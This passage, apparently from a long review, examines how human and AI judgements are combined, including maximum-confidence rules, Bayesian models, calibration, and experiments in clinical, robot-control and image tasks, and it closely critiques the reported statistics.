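This calculation assumes that the errors are independent. If the doctor looked only at the scan, and the AI's 30% already reflects everything the scan can reveal, then the right answer is 30%, and the calculation reaches 63% by counting the same evidence twice. Nalisnick and colleagues prove that the method always distorts a perfect AI's probabilities in this way if the person has seen nothing extra and their answers are at all informative.

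They also tested the method on about 29,000 classifications of photographs by 145 people, varying how well calibrated the AI was. The best-calibrated AI never gave the best combined result. In a second test, on skin lesions, computer models stood in for the people. The best-calibrated AI gave the best combined result when the simulated person saw only the patient's age and sex and the location of the lesion, none of which the AI saw. When both used the same image, the combined result was most accurate with the worst-calibrated AI.

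One remedy is to estimate the overlap and allow for it. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* (2024) adds a correlation between the person's and the machine's judgements to the Bayesian model and estimates it from data. The model also estimates how the person's confidence ratings relate to underlying probabilities, so the two judges don't have to use the scale in the same way.

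Bayes' rule can also produce a conclusion that neither judge would reach alone, which MCS never does. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that affects one person in a thousand. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people, and their errors are independent. A flag from either one alone means a 6.5% probability of disease. If both flag the same patient, the probability is 83%. But each judge, reporting 6.5%, would conclude "no disease", so MCS would leave the patient untreated.

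Most of that paper is about people who combine the evidence in their heads. Someone who knew exactly how their own information related to the AI's would never do worse, on average, after seeing the AI's answer. For anyone else, the benefit is the value of what the AI adds minus the loss from using it badly. Amin and colleagues study one such mistake, correlation neglect, in which a person treats the AI's answer as independent evidence although it partly rests on facts the person already has.

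In their model, a person estimates a number, and λ is the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has. If λ is below one half, seeing the AI's estimate always helps. Above one half, it helps only if the AI's precision (one divided by the variance of its error) exceeds a threshold:

AI's precision > (τ₀ + τ_H) × (2λ − 1)

Here τ_H is the precision of the person's own information and τ₀ is the precision of general background knowledge. Suppose both equal 1 and λ is 0.6. An AI with a precision below 0.4 makes the person worse. Between 0.4 and about 1.2, the person with the AI does better than either alone. Above that, the AI does better alone. If λ is 0.75 or more, complementarity is impossible at any precision.

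These thresholds are better read as an illustration than a forecast, because the person in the model knows how precise the AI is and gives its estimate full weight. The students in Yaniv's experiments gave advice too little weight. Underweighting advice would partly cancel out the double counting.

### When nobody knows how good the AI is

People often use an AI on a new task without knowing how accurate it will be. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, ask when such a person can still be sure of gaining from it. In their basic model, the person predicts a number and considers a range of possibilities for how closely the AI tracks the truth. Let δ be the weakest link (covariance) between the AI's prediction and the truth that the person thinks possible, and γ the strongest link between the AI's errors and their own. Some way of using the AI is guaranteed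 to reduce the person's expected squared error only if

γ < δ × (the share of variation in the person's judgements that is noise)

If the two sets of errors are unrelated or tend to go in opposite directions, any positive δ meets the condition. If they tend to go in the same direction, the condition is harder to meet for better experts. For example, when only a fifth of the variation in an expert's judgements is noise, δ must be more than five times γ. The guarantee is also weaker than complementarity, because it compares the result only with the person alone.

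Byun and Wilder then measured the correlation between people's errors and those of two language models, GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini, which OpenAI has since superseded. The correlation was 0.22 on forecasts of the results of 43 social science experiments and 0.96 on a set of questions about future events. The second figure is hard to interpret because the people's forecasts had a mean squared error of 0.51, whereas answering 50% to every yes-or-no question would give 0.25. Something systematic seems to have affected both the people's and the models' forecasts.

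Prompting the model to reason as a contrarian lowered the correlation to 0.50 on the questions about events and to −0.34 on the social science experiments. No other prompt made the correlation negative. On the experiments, combining the contrarian forecasts with people's reduced the error by about 6% compared with the best use of people's forecasts alone.

### Matching the AI's confidence to the person's

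In an advisor design, people are likely to assume that they should be more inclined to say "yes" when the AI gives "yes" a higher probability. Corvelo Benz and Gomez-Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, examine when this principle is sound. They call the AI's confidence aligned with the person's if, whenever the person and the AI both give one group of cases at least as high a probability of "yes" as another group, the first group contains at least as large a share of "yes" cases.

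Calibration doesn't ensure this. The doctor who was right on all the scans where the AI was confident and on 40% of the rest is a counterexample, if mistakes are equally common on malignant and benign scans. Among scans the doctor calls malignant, all are malignant when the AI gives a 20% probability of cancer, but at most 40% are malignant when it gives 40%. A doctor who took the AI's higher probability as a stronger sign of cancer would be misled.

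With perfect alignment, the best policy is to say "yes" when the AI's probability is above a cut-off that depends on the person's own confidence. MCS also uses cut-offs, but fixes them in advance. For example, if a doctor is 70% confident that a case is malignant, MCS decides "malignant" whenever the AI's probability of malignancy is above 30%. Alignment guarantees that some set of cut-offs is best, but these may not be the ones MCS uses. The proposed way to achieve alignment is to calibrate the AI separately within groups of cases, including groups defined by the person's confidence. This again requires records of both judgements and the correct answer.

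*Collaborative Prediction* (2025) studies two parties who exchange predictions over several rounds. It assumes that each party's predictions are calibrated given the other's last prediction, a stronger assumption than Peng and colleagues make. If a party's predictions fully meet this condition, their average squared error can't be higher than that of the predictions they respond to.

Alignment also makes the best policy easier to learn. Suppose a person uses four levels of confidence and an AI uses 100. Without alignment, the person may have to learn the right decision for each of 400 combinations, but with it they need only four cut-offs, one for each of their own confidence levels. Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026) prove in *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* that, with H levels for the person and B for the AI, the total loss from imperfect decisions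 over T cases can grow at least as fast as √(H × B × T) without alignment. With perfect alignment, a simple learning algorithm keeps the loss to the order of √(H × T × log T), however many levels the AI uses.

The result assumes that the learner finds out the right answer after every case, which many doctors never do. It also describes an algorithm, and people may learn less efficiently. On data from two experiments with people, assuming alignment still helped the algorithm when alignment was imperfect, as long as a weaker form held.

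### Counting who corrected whom

Once researchers know the right answers, they can see how a pair gained or lost accuracy by counting the patterns from the first section. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, write each pattern as three digits, for the initial judgement, the AI's answer and the final decision, with 1 for right and 0 for wrong. So 101 means that the person was right, the AI was wrong and the final decision was right. They define two conditions:

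- **Human correction:** P(101) > P(010). When the final decision sides with the person against the AI, it is right more often than wrong.
- **Algorithmic correction:** P(011) > P(100). When the final decision sides with the AI against the person, it is right more often than wrong.

Their Theorem 1 applies when the final decision always keeps an answer that the person and the AI share. Complementarity then occurs exactly when both conditions hold. The theorem covers MCS, which always keeps a shared answer. Both conditions fail in the example where MCS was right only 60% of the time.

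People sometimes abandon an answer that the AI shares, for better or worse. Theorem 4 allows for this. Complementarity occurs exactly when

P(101) − P(010) > P(110) − P(001)

and

P(011) − P(100) > P(110) − P(001)

The right-hand side is the net loss from abandoning shared answers. Subtracting the AI's accuracy from the final accuracy gives the first inequality, and subtracting the person's accuracy instead gives the second. The theorem therefore holds for any set of results, so no experiment could confirm or refute it. It is useful for showing where a pair's gains and losses came from.

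The theorem of Peng and colleagues covers rules that use a separate probability for each case, although the paper describes it as applying to rules that use only the judges' overall accuracy. The theorem proves that such rules can't be guaranteed to succeed, but they still may. The two papers are compatible because Peng and colleagues show that confidence alone can't ensure that disagreements go to the right judge, while the other paper measures how often they did.

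### Seven clinical studies

Campagner and colleagues applied the conditions to seven datasets from clinicians who followed the two-step procedure. The studies of spinal X-rays and colorectal lesions used working AI systems, and the other five used simulated AI.

| Study | Person alone | AI alone | Final decision | Kept own answer: rightly (101) / wrongly (010) | Switched to AI's answer: rightly (011) / wrongly (100) |
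|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heartbeat patterns (ECG) | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 71 / 102 | 71 / 12 |
| Gastrointestinal bleeding | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 410 / 649 | 376 / 75 |
| Knee MRI | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 202 / 238 | 46 / 21 |
| Small-bowel lesions | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 336 / 350 | 184 / 61 |
| Spinal X-rays | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 45 / 9 | 38 / 5 |
| Ulcerative colitis | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 494 / 345 | 174 / 141 |
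| Colorectal lesions | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.80 | 954 / 251 | 827 / 540 |

The knee study is the radiology experiment described earlier. The radiologists correctly overrode the AI 202 times but wrongly refused its advice 238 times, which put them 36 decisions behind it. They lost another ten by abandoning right answers that the AI shared (11 times) more often than wrong ones (once). Together, these 46 decisions out of 1,548 account for the gap between their final accuracy of 0.77 and the AI's 0.80. (The data differ slightly from the earlier account, in which the radiologists were right 79% of the time alone and 12 people judging 120 scans would have made 1,440 decisions.)

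In all seven studies, the final decisions were more accurate than the person alone. In the last three studies in the table, the person was also more accurate than the AI, so the final decisions were more accurate than either alone, which is complementarity. In the other four, the AI was more accurate than the person, and the final decisions didn't improve enough to match it.

Campagner and colleagues suggest a different explanation for the four failures, which they call a "dominance trap". On this view, a much stronger AI discourages people from correcting it. If so, clinicians in those studies should often have given up right answers for wrong advice. The counts allow a check, using the two reliance ratios from the first section:

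| Study | AI's lead over the person (percentage points) | Kept a right answer against wrong advice (RSR) | Switched to correct advice (RAIR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heartbeat patterns (ECG) | +11 | 86% | 41% |
| Gastrointestinal bleeding | +10 | 85% | 37% |
| Knee MRI | +4 | 91% | 16% |
| Small-bowel lesions | +3 | 85% | 34% |
| Spinal X-rays | −1 | 90% | 81% |
| Ulcerative colitis | −3 | 78% | 34% |
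| Colorectal lesions | −4 | 64% | 77% |

In the four failures, clinicians rejected wrong advice 85% to 91% of the time, more often than in two of the three successes. But they also rejected correct advice 59% to 84% of the time, and this under-reliance was their main problem. If the knee radiologists had accepted correct advice a third of the time instead of a sixth, with everything else unchanged, they would have slightly outperformed the AI.

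A stronger AI makes complementarity harder, but the counts suggest that this is because the AI is right in more of the disagreements, not because people become complacent. Habitually keeping one's own answer is then more often a mistake. Clinicians accepted 34% of correct advice in both the small-bowel lesion and ulcerative colitis studies, and those judging colitis were worse at rejecting wrong advice. But only the colitis study showed complementarity, because the clinician was right in 55% of disagreements, compared with 43% for small-bowel lesions. The two studies involved different clinicians doing different tasks, so they can't show how the same people would respond to a better AI. They do show that people can fail to beat a strong AI while resisting most of its mistakes.

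The successes may not be entirely due to the AI either, since some clinicians may have benefited from a second look. In the colitis study, the final decisions included 70 more right answers than the initial judgements. About half of that gain came from cases where the clinician and the AI had agreed at first. In those cases, clinicians abandoned a shared wrong answer 52 times and a shared right answer 15 times.

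The spinal X-ray study had the largest gain, and its clinicians rejected most wrong advice and accepted most correct advice. But it was the smallest study, with seven orthopaedists and 288 decisions. Clinicians accepted about four-fifths of correct advice in the two studies with a working AI, compared with 16% to 41% in the five with a simulated one. The studies differ in too many other ways to say whether using a working AI caused the higher acceptance.

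## A direct comparison in a robot-control task

The clinicians in those seven studies always made the final decision, so the results don't show how well a rule would have done on the same cases. In the robot experiment introduced earlier, Nguyen and colleagues compared people's final decisions after AI advice with the choices of MCS. A workshop version by Nguyen, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2025), *Is Confidence All You Need?*, describes this as the first use of MCS with a person and an AI.

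The researchers took the idea from the experiments with pairs of people. In 2020, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy had found less encouraging results with an AI advisor. Showing people the AI's confidence helped them judge when to trust it, but didn't improve joint decisions. Bhattacharyya, Nguyen and colleagues, in *Towards Intelligent Decision Support Systems in Robotics*, suggested that this was because the person still made the final decision, so the more confident answer wasn't always chosen.

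### The task and the simulated AI

Participants drove two identical-looking simulated robots, one after the other, through a narrow doorway towards a traffic cone. Both robots responded to the keyboard with a slight delay, and participants had to pick the one that responded faster. The delays differed by 20 to 100 milliseconds. The difference shrank after two right answers in a row and grew after each wrong one, which kept everyone's accuracy at around 70%.

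The researchers recruited 100 people online. Each did 100 trials in about an hour, following the two-step procedure with confidence ratings from 1 to 4. The researchers excluded 20 people from the analysis for being right less than 65% of the time or giving the same confidence rating on more than 95 trials.

The AI was a simulation that did not observe the robots. It was right 70% of the time, and its confidence ratings came from 100 earlier participants who had done the task without an AI. When the AI was right, its rating came from trials of the same difficulty on which those people had been right, and when it was wrong, from trials on which they had been wrong.

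The high-sensitivity version of the AI used ratings from people with an AUROC2 of at least 0.65, and the low-sensitivity version used ratings from people with an AUROC2 of 0.55 or less. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one version. Since the two versions were equally accurate, differences between the groups should come from the confidence ratings.

### How people changed their answers

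Nguyen and colleagues counted helpful changes, from a wrong answer to a right one, and harmful changes, from a right answer to a wrong one.

| | High-sensitivity AI | Low-sensitivity AI |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 42 | 38 |
| Helpful changes | 42.5% | 28.4% |
| Harmful changes | 11.0% | 25.6% |
| Unexplained remainder | 46.5% | 46.0% |
| Helpful changes as a share of helpful and harmful ones | 80% | 53% |

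The paper defines the helpful and harmful percentages as shares of all changes. With only two robots to choose from, every change of answer must be either helpful or harmful, so the percentages should add up to 100%, but they add up to about 54% in both groups. The researchers may have counted changes in confidence alone as changes, or averaged over participants and entered zero for both percentages for anyone who never changed an answer. The last row of the table avoids this problem by leaving out the other 46% or so, though it is only approximate if the original figures are averages over participants.

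People with the low-sensitivity AI did about as well as they would have by choosing at random whether to switch when the AI disagreed with them. The person and the AI were each right about 70% of the time, so when they disagreed, each was right about half the time, and random switching would have led to about as many helpful changes as harmful ones. People with the high-sensitivity AI did much better than that, which suggests that they used its confidence ratings to decide when to switch.

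These figures don't show how often people switched, so we can't use them to work out rates of over-reliance or under-reliance. Someone who changed five answers and improved four of them would score the same 80% as someone who changed 50 and improved 40.

The researchers also measured how differently each person and their AI used the confidence scale. Their measure, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, is zero when both give the four ratings in the same proportions and rises as the proportions diverge. People whose proportions differed more from the AI's made less accurate final decisions, and this difference accounted for 18% of the variation in accuracy (r² = 0.18).

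This doesn't show that the mismatch lowered accuracy. The analysis combined both groups, so some of the link may reflect which AI people had. A person who gave nearly the same rating every time would also tend to differ from the AI, and would have little idea when to doubt their own answer. The measure also ignores which trials received which ratings, so two judges could match perfectly and still be confident about different trials.

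### MCS against people and a bandit

On trials where the person and the AI disagreed, people's final decisions were more accurate than their initial judgements. MCS was more accurate than those final decisions (t = 8.52, p < 0.001) and than a second automatic method, a Thompson sampling bandit (t = 4.74, p < 0.001).

A bandit algorithm learns by trial and error which of several options succeeds most often. Here the options are following the person and following the AI. Thompson sampling keeps a range of plausible success rates for each option, draws one value at random from each range, and follows the option with the higher value. The ranges narrow as results come in, so the algorithm experiments less over time.

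Suppose the person has been right in 12 of the first 20 disagreements and the AI in the other eight. If the algorithm began with no preference, it would now follow the person about nine times in ten. It would still follow the AI occasionally, in case the early results were due to luck.

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that confidence on each trial predicts accuracy better than overall performance does. The experiment was a poor test of this, because the person and the AI were about equally accurate by design. A bandit that learned only who was right more often had almost nothing to learn, and should have settled about half of the disagreements correctly. Yet the smaller t value suggests that the bandit came closer to MCS than people did. The paper describes the bandit in one sentence and leaves out what information it used.

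### Two accuracy figures for the same condition

Nguyen and colleagues report two accuracies for MCS with the high-sensitivity AI. One is 64.28%, compared with 60.24% for people's final decisions with the same AI. The other is 74.95%, compared with 70.47% for MCS with the low-sensitivity AI. They don't say which trials each figure covers.

The lower pair probably covers only disagreements, and the higher pair covers all trials. The lower figures would be too low for all trials, since everyone in the analysis was right at least 65% of the time. If a person and an AI are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, both are right on 49% of trials and they disagree on 42%. With 64.28% of disagreements settled correctly, MCS would be right on 76% of all trials, close to the higher figure of 74.95%.

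If this is correct, MCS was more accurate than people's final decisions by four percentage points when the person and the AI disagreed, and by less than two points over all trials. With the high-sensitivity AI, MCS was right about 75% of the time, compared with about 70% for either the person or the AI alone, which would be complementarity. With the low-sensitivity AI, MCS gained almost nothing.

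The text may instead mislabel the figures. If 64.28% and 60.24% were the accuracy of people's final decisions with the high- and low-sensitivity AI, there would be one figure for each combination of method and AI, and MCS would lead by more than ten points with each AI. The test statistics fit this reading better. They imply 2,415 observations for each method, and if each observation was one trial, a four-point lead would give a t of about 3, while a ten-point lead would give about 8. But people with the low-sensitivity AI would then have been right on 60% of disagreements, which is hard to explain when they started at about 50% and barely half of their changes helped.

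MCS does better either way, but how much better is uncertain. The tests also seem to treat repeated observations from only 80 people as independent, so the evidence is probably weaker than the p-values suggest.

### When the AI's confidence is a poor guide

To see why MCS did badly with the low-sensitivity AI, the researchers matched that AI's trials with the answers of all participants who had faced the same difference in delay. They then compared MCS with the more accurate member of each virtual pair, which did slightly better (t = −1.15, reported p < 0.001).

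Those two numbers can't both be right, because a t of that size corresponds to a p of about 0.25. If the t is correct, chance could easily have produced the difference. The result would then show that MCS failed to beat the better partner, which is weaker than the paper's claim that pairing people with such an AI "hurts performance".

Nguyen and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the AI's misplaced confidence. When an AI is too confident, as System B was in the first section, its answer overrides the person's correct one.

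However, a low AUROC2 doesn't mean that an AI is overconfident. Ratings that vary at random also make joint decisions worse, because they obscure the information in the person's ratings. Suppose that, on disagreements, a person gives a 3 on 60% of their right answers and 40% of their wrong ones, and a 2 otherwise. A rule that followed the person when they gave a 3 and the AI when they gave a 2 would settle 60% of disagreements correctly. If the AI's ratings are spread randomly and evenly from 1 to 4, MCS settles only 52.5% correctly. Here, a designer would do better to ignore the AI's confidence.

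### Whether people knew about the rule

A diagram of the procedure places MCS after the person's chance to revise, but Nguyen and colleagues don't state which of the person's two confidence ratings they used for it. If they used the rating from before the advice, the experiment compares the two designs cleanly, because the AI could not have influenced the judgements used in MCS.

If MCS used the later rating, people who had switched to the AI's answer no longer disagreed with it. MCS could then change a final decision only when someone had kept their own answer but was less confident than the AI, so its advantage would come entirely from correcting those people.

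The paper also doesn't explain how MCS settled ties. If a person and an AI each used the four ratings equally often and independently, a quarter of their disagreements would end in a tie.

The paper also doesn't mention telling participants that a rule could overrule them. The researchers asked for a final answer and seem to have applied both MCS and the bandit to the recorded data afterwards. The experiment therefore compares an advisor design that participants used with a collaborator design that none of them experienced.

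People might rate their confidence differently if they knew that their ratings settled disagreements. In Bang's experiments, partners under MCS moved their ratings towards each other's. *Learning to Make Collective Decisions* (Mahmoodi, Bang and colleagues, 2013) analysed 29 pairs who did the visual task and saw each other's confidence. Partners became more confident over the 256 trials, and did so faster in pairs who could also talk.

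The researchers then trained an algorithm to make the joint decisions from the two ratings. It beat the better partner in the silent pairs but not in the pairs who talked, and it did worse when confidence rose faster. Those pairs had little reason to exaggerate, because no rule gave the decision to the more confident partner. But a robot operator who had seen MCS overrule a correct answer would have a clear reason to choose 4 next time.

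### What a simulated AI can show

A simulated AI lets researchers change one property at a time. Retraining a real model to give more informative confidence ratings might also change its accuracy, which would make it hard to tell which change had affected people. In this experiment, the AI's accuracy stayed at 70%, so the results are good evidence that informative confidence ratings help people decide when to switch.

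It says less about how well MCS would work with a real AI, because three features of the simulation favoured the rule:

- **Equal accuracy.** The changing difficulty kept people close to the AI's 70%. MCS works best when partners are similarly accurate.
- **A shared confidence scale.** The AI's ratings came from people doing the same task, so its 3 meant roughly what a participant's 3 meant. The numbers from a real model might mean something quite different.
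- **Unrelated errors.** The researchers seem to have fixed how often the AI was wrong without regard to which drives were misleading. Independent errors are also the condition under which MCS is provably the best rule.

The last of these may matter most. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) describes partners whose errors are highly correlated as sharing blind spots. A real AI that watched the same drive might share the operator's blind spots. For example, if an operator barely turned one of the robots, neither the operator nor the AI would have much evidence of that robot's delay.

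MCS would gain less if the partners tended to make the same errors. Suppose both partners are still right 70% of the time, but their errors have a correlation of 0.5. They would disagree on 21% of trials instead of 42%. If MCS still settled 64% of disagreements correctly, its gain over either partner alone would fall from about six percentage points to about three.

### The same task with pairs of people

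The AI's confidence ratings probably came from *Group Decision-Making in Robot Teleoperation* (Nguyen, Fleming and colleagues, 2025), an experiment in which 100 people did the same task without an AI. The researchers kept 80 of them and, as Koriat had done, combined their answers into virtual pairs, using all 3,160 possible pairings. Overall, MCS was more accurate than the better member of the pair.

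The advantage of MCS shrank as the gap between the members' success rates grew. When the gap was more than eight percentage points, MCS did worse than the better member.

The results for sensitivity are harder to interpret. MCS did worse than the better member when both people had an AUROC2 below 0.55, and did better when one person was below 0.55 and the other above 0.65. The paper also reports that MCS did better when both were above 0.65, but it gives a t of 1.39 and a p below 0.0001. A t of 1.39 corresponds to a p of about 0.17, so the printed numbers don't show a reliable advantage for the pairs that should have gained most.

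The number of pairs also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Each person appears in 79 pairs, and the matched trials produced only 1,932 disagreements, fewer than one per pair on average.

### Related tests

Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with an AI. In the closest independent test, Li and Steyvers had 110 people judge which colour of dot was most common in a three-second animation. They varied the accuracy and sensitivity of the AI's advice, and people made better decisions when the sensitivity was higher. This supports the finding about how people use confidence, but it doesn't test MCS because participants always made the final decision.

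*Beyond AI advice* (2026) compares an advisor design with a method that combines independent judgements, and finds the advisor design less accurate. Its model separates two possible reasons, that people take too little advice and that they can't tell correct advice from wrong. In the model, people who accept nearly all advice or hardly any have to be better at telling correct advice from wrong to match the combined judgements. Nguyen and colleagues don't report how often people accepted correct and wrong advice, so the robot experiment can't separate the two reasons.

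## Experiments on what makes people revise after AI advice

In the robot experiment, people with the high-sensitivity AI made about four helpful changes for every harmful one. This ratio doesn't explain what prompts people to change their judgements. Other researchers have varied an AI's confidence, its track record and the number of AIs, and recorded when people gave up their first judgement.

### The confidence gap

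People mostly switch when they are unsure and the AI appears sure. *AI-Assisted Decision-making* (Tejeda, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) estimated how much people relied on an AI from one image to the next and found that reliance depended on the gap between their confidence and the AI's.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) includes an analysis of 206 disagreements between an AI and 27 people solving visual puzzles. The more confident people were in their initial judgement, the less likely they were to adopt the AI's answer (odds ratio 0.58). If this odds ratio applies to each point on the five-point confidence scale, someone who adopts the AI's answer half the time at a confidence of 2 would adopt it about a quarter of the time at 4.

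Showing people the AI's confidence seems to matter mainly when that confidence is high. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020), it made little difference when the AI's confidence was between 50% and 80%, and the effect came from the more confident predictions.

MCS makes the same comparison mechanically, whereas people make it more loosely. Someone who is overconfident in their own answer can ignore a warning they should have heeded.

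### People who used an AI well

The best evidence that people can make this comparison well comes from *An Empirical Investigation of Reliance on AI-Assistance in a Noisy-Image Classification Task*, by Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers. In 2022, they had 132 people sort 256 distorted photographs into 16 categories, such as bear, boat and chair. An image classifier helped with three-quarters of the photographs. It marked the likely categories in green, with darker shades for higher confidence. Each person worked with one of three classifiers, one less accurate than people, one about as accurate and one more accurate.

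People did better with the AI than without it, even when the classifier was worse than they were. The researchers calculated a ceiling for joint accuracy by counting a photograph as correct if either the person or the AI got it right alone. People came close to this ceiling with all three classifiers.

This is the strongest case for the advisor design. Any rule that picks one of the two answers has the same ceiling, and MCS would reach it only if the more confident judge were right whenever the two disagreed and one of them was right. If people come close to the ceiling by themselves, a rule can improve their accuracy only slightly.

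Tejeda Lemus and colleagues suggest three reasons for the result. People are experts at recognising everyday objects and know when they can't make one out. Rating their confidence made them stop and think. They also saw the right answer after every photograph, so they could learn when the AI was reliable. The experiment can't show which reason mattered, because all three applied to everyone.

Another likely reason is that people could check the AI's suggestions. Someone who sees only a grey blur can look again for the outline of a truck after the AI suggests "truck", whereas a loan officer can't see whether an applicant will default by rereading the application.

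The ceiling is an estimate based on unassisted answers. The AI's answer appeared with the photograph, so the researchers had no initial judgements for the assisted trials. The clearest gain over the AI alone came with the weakest classifier. With the other two, people's accuracy was closer to the AI's own.

### When showing confidence helps

*How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and Hybrid Human-AI Performance*, by Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers, reports a 2023 experiment that used similar photographs but recorded initial judgements. In it, 66 people saw the AI's confidence in every category and another 69 saw only its top answer. Final decisions were more accurate than initial judgements in every group. The table gives the effect of showing confidence.

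| Classifier | Odds of a correct final decision | Odds of switching |
|---|---|---|
| Less accurate than people | −23% | +56% |
| About as accurate | No significant change | +41% |
| More accurate than people | +14% | −30% |

For someone who would otherwise be right 70% of the time, these changes in odds lower accuracy by about six percentage points with the worst classifier and raise it by about three with the best.

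The researchers suspect that the worst classifier's confidence misled people because it was also the most poorly calibrated, but they note that they couldn't separate this from the effect of its low accuracy. The display also showed the AI's second and third choices, not just its confidence. Each group had only 20 to 24 people. The analysis adjusted for image noise but apparently not for differences between people, so the effects are less certain than the reported intervals suggest.

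### Confidence that points the wrong way

In *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (2026), Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues set a simulated AI's stated confidence to high, medium or low for each of 20 logic puzzles. The 184 participants chose from five options on each puzzle and could revise their answer after seeing the AI's advice, which was right on half the puzzles. The puzzles were hard, and people in a pilot study got about 26% right, compared with the 20% expected from guessing.

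In the paper, "calibrated" means that the AI's confidence was high for a right answer or low for a wrong one. This was true of eight puzzles, and the reverse, "miscalibrated", was true of seven. Advice raised people's accuracy by 20 percentage points on the calibrated puzzles and by two points on the miscalibrated ones.

The paper reports people's errors as odds ratios, which convert roughly as follows:

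| AI's answer | AI's confidence | Error | Approximate rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Low | Over-reliance | 1 in 8 |
| Wrong | High | Over-reliance | 1 in 3 |
| Right | High | Under-reliance | Just over 1 in 3 |
| Right | Low | Under-reliance | More than 4 in 5 |

Fregosi and colleagues suggest that people may have become more stubborn because they sensed when the AI's confidence didn't match its accuracy. A simpler explanation is that people preferred confident advice. Correct advice counted as miscalibrated in this experiment exactly when the AI's confidence was low, so that preference would produce the same pattern.

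The experiment also does not compare a calibrated AI with a miscalibrated one. Every participant saw both helpful and misleading labels from the same AI, and even a perfectly calibrated AI is sometimes wrong when it is confident. The researchers gave everyone the same puzzles with the same labels in the same order, so some of the difference could come from the puzzles.

### Overstating confidence on purpose

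Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) had earlier proposed in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* that an AI should sometimes overstate its confidence. Their participants judged paintings, city photographs, sarcastic comments and people's incomes. In place of an AI's advice, they used the average answer of earlier participants.

The researchers first observed that people adjusted their response to the advice only about half the time. They trained small neural networks to predict who would adjust and by how much, and then searched for the change in displayed confidence that would produce the best final answers. Their formula was:

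displayed confidence = 1 / (1 + e^−(α × A + β))

A is the log-odds of the original confidence, so α = 1 and β = 0 leave the confidence unchanged. A positive β raises every confidence value. For example, with α = 1 and β = 1, 50% becomes 73% and 60% becomes 80%.

When the researchers tested their best version on new participants, final accuracy rose on nearly all the tasks. Participants in the UK did two of the tasks, and their final accuracy was 8.5 percentage points higher for paintings and 1.7 points higher for cities than with the original confidence.

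The advice was right 78% to 90% of the time, while people alone had been right 64% to 73% of the time, so almost anything that makes people switch more will improve their accuracy. For example, if a person judges 64% of paintings correctly, the advice is correct for 90%, and their errors are independent, the advice is right in about 84% of disagreements.

Fregosi and colleagues present their results as partly at odds with this proposal, but the two experiments changed different things. Vodrahalli and colleagues raised the AI's confidence while keeping its answers in the same order from least to most confident, which worsens calibration but leaves AUROC2 unchanged. On Fregosi and colleagues' miscalibrated puzzles, the labels showed high confidence when the AI was wrong and low confidence when it was right.

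The puzzle results suggest that overstating the AI's confidence would have helped those participants. Their AI was right about twice as often as they were, and high confidence raised their acceptance of correct advice more than their acceptance of wrong advice. The benefit might not last once people noticed how often a confident AI was wrong. Vodrahalli and colleagues acknowledge that their method can mislead users and say it isn't suitable for practical use. It would also work poorly with MCS, which would then choose the AI's answer in almost every disagreement.

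### Confident accusations

People sometimes reject AI advice given with high confidence. Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025), in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, asked 373 people whether written accounts of events such as car accidents were truthful. A fictitious AI rated each account on a scale from −50 (deceptive) to 50 (truthful). Participants learned that the AI was right either 54% or 89% of the time.

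People followed the more accurate AI more closely. But they deviated more from the AI's judgement of an account when the AI was more confident, especially when it judged the account deceptive. Human involvement either lowered the AI's accuracy or made no difference.

The paper offers several explanations. People generally assume that others are honest, calling someone a liar has negative social consequences, and participants overestimated their ability to detect lies. Earlier research had found that people without special training detect lies no better than chance.

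Part of the result may come from the scale, if the paper measured deviation as distance on it. Someone who ignored the AI and always gave a mildly trusting rating of 10 would be 15 points from a hesitant accusation of −5, 35 from a confident "truthful" of 45, and 55 from a confident accusation of −45. They would therefore seem to reject confident accusations most strongly. Either way, the AI's confidence didn't persuade people to accuse someone.

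### People's confidence moves towards the AI's

An AI's confidence can also change how confident people are in their own answers. In *As Confidence Aligns* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025), 270 people predicted from census data whether individuals earned more than $50,000 a year. They judged 40 cases alone, 40 with an AI and another 40 alone. The AI was right 80% of the time, and its average confidence was also about 80%. People alone were right 64% of the time.

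The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three roles for the middle stage. In every role, participants gave their own answer and confidence before seeing the AI's.

- **Advisor:** the person saw the AI's answer and made the final decision.
- **Peer collaborator:** the more confident answer counted, with ties settled at random. This is MCS.
- **Decision-maker under supervision:** the AI's answer always counted, and the person only watched.

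Half of the participants in each role also learned the right answer after every case.

Participants' average confidence moved closer to the AI's in the middle stage and was still closer in the last stage than at the start, but their accuracy didn't change. The role made no significant difference to this shift in confidence, so even watching the AI seems to have been enough to cause it. Feedback weakened the shift. Among people who received it, confidence in the last stage was not significantly closer to the AI's than at the start.

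The cause is less certain because no group did all 120 cases without an AI. Most people began less confident than the AI, so a general rise in confidence with practice would also have narrowed the gap. Li and colleagues point out that some people who began more confident than the AI became less so, but unusually high ratings often fall when researchers measure them again. The finding still fits the confidence matching that Bang observed between people.

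The role affected how people's confidence was used. Participants with poorly calibrated confidence tended to make less accurate joint decisions. This link was stronger under MCS (r = −0.43) than in the advisor role (r = −0.22), though with 90 people in each role, the difference could be chance. In the advisor role, poorly calibrated people accepted less correct advice but also less wrong advice. Under MCS, the rule more often rejected their correct answers and more often kept their wrong ones.

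### What the drift means for MCS

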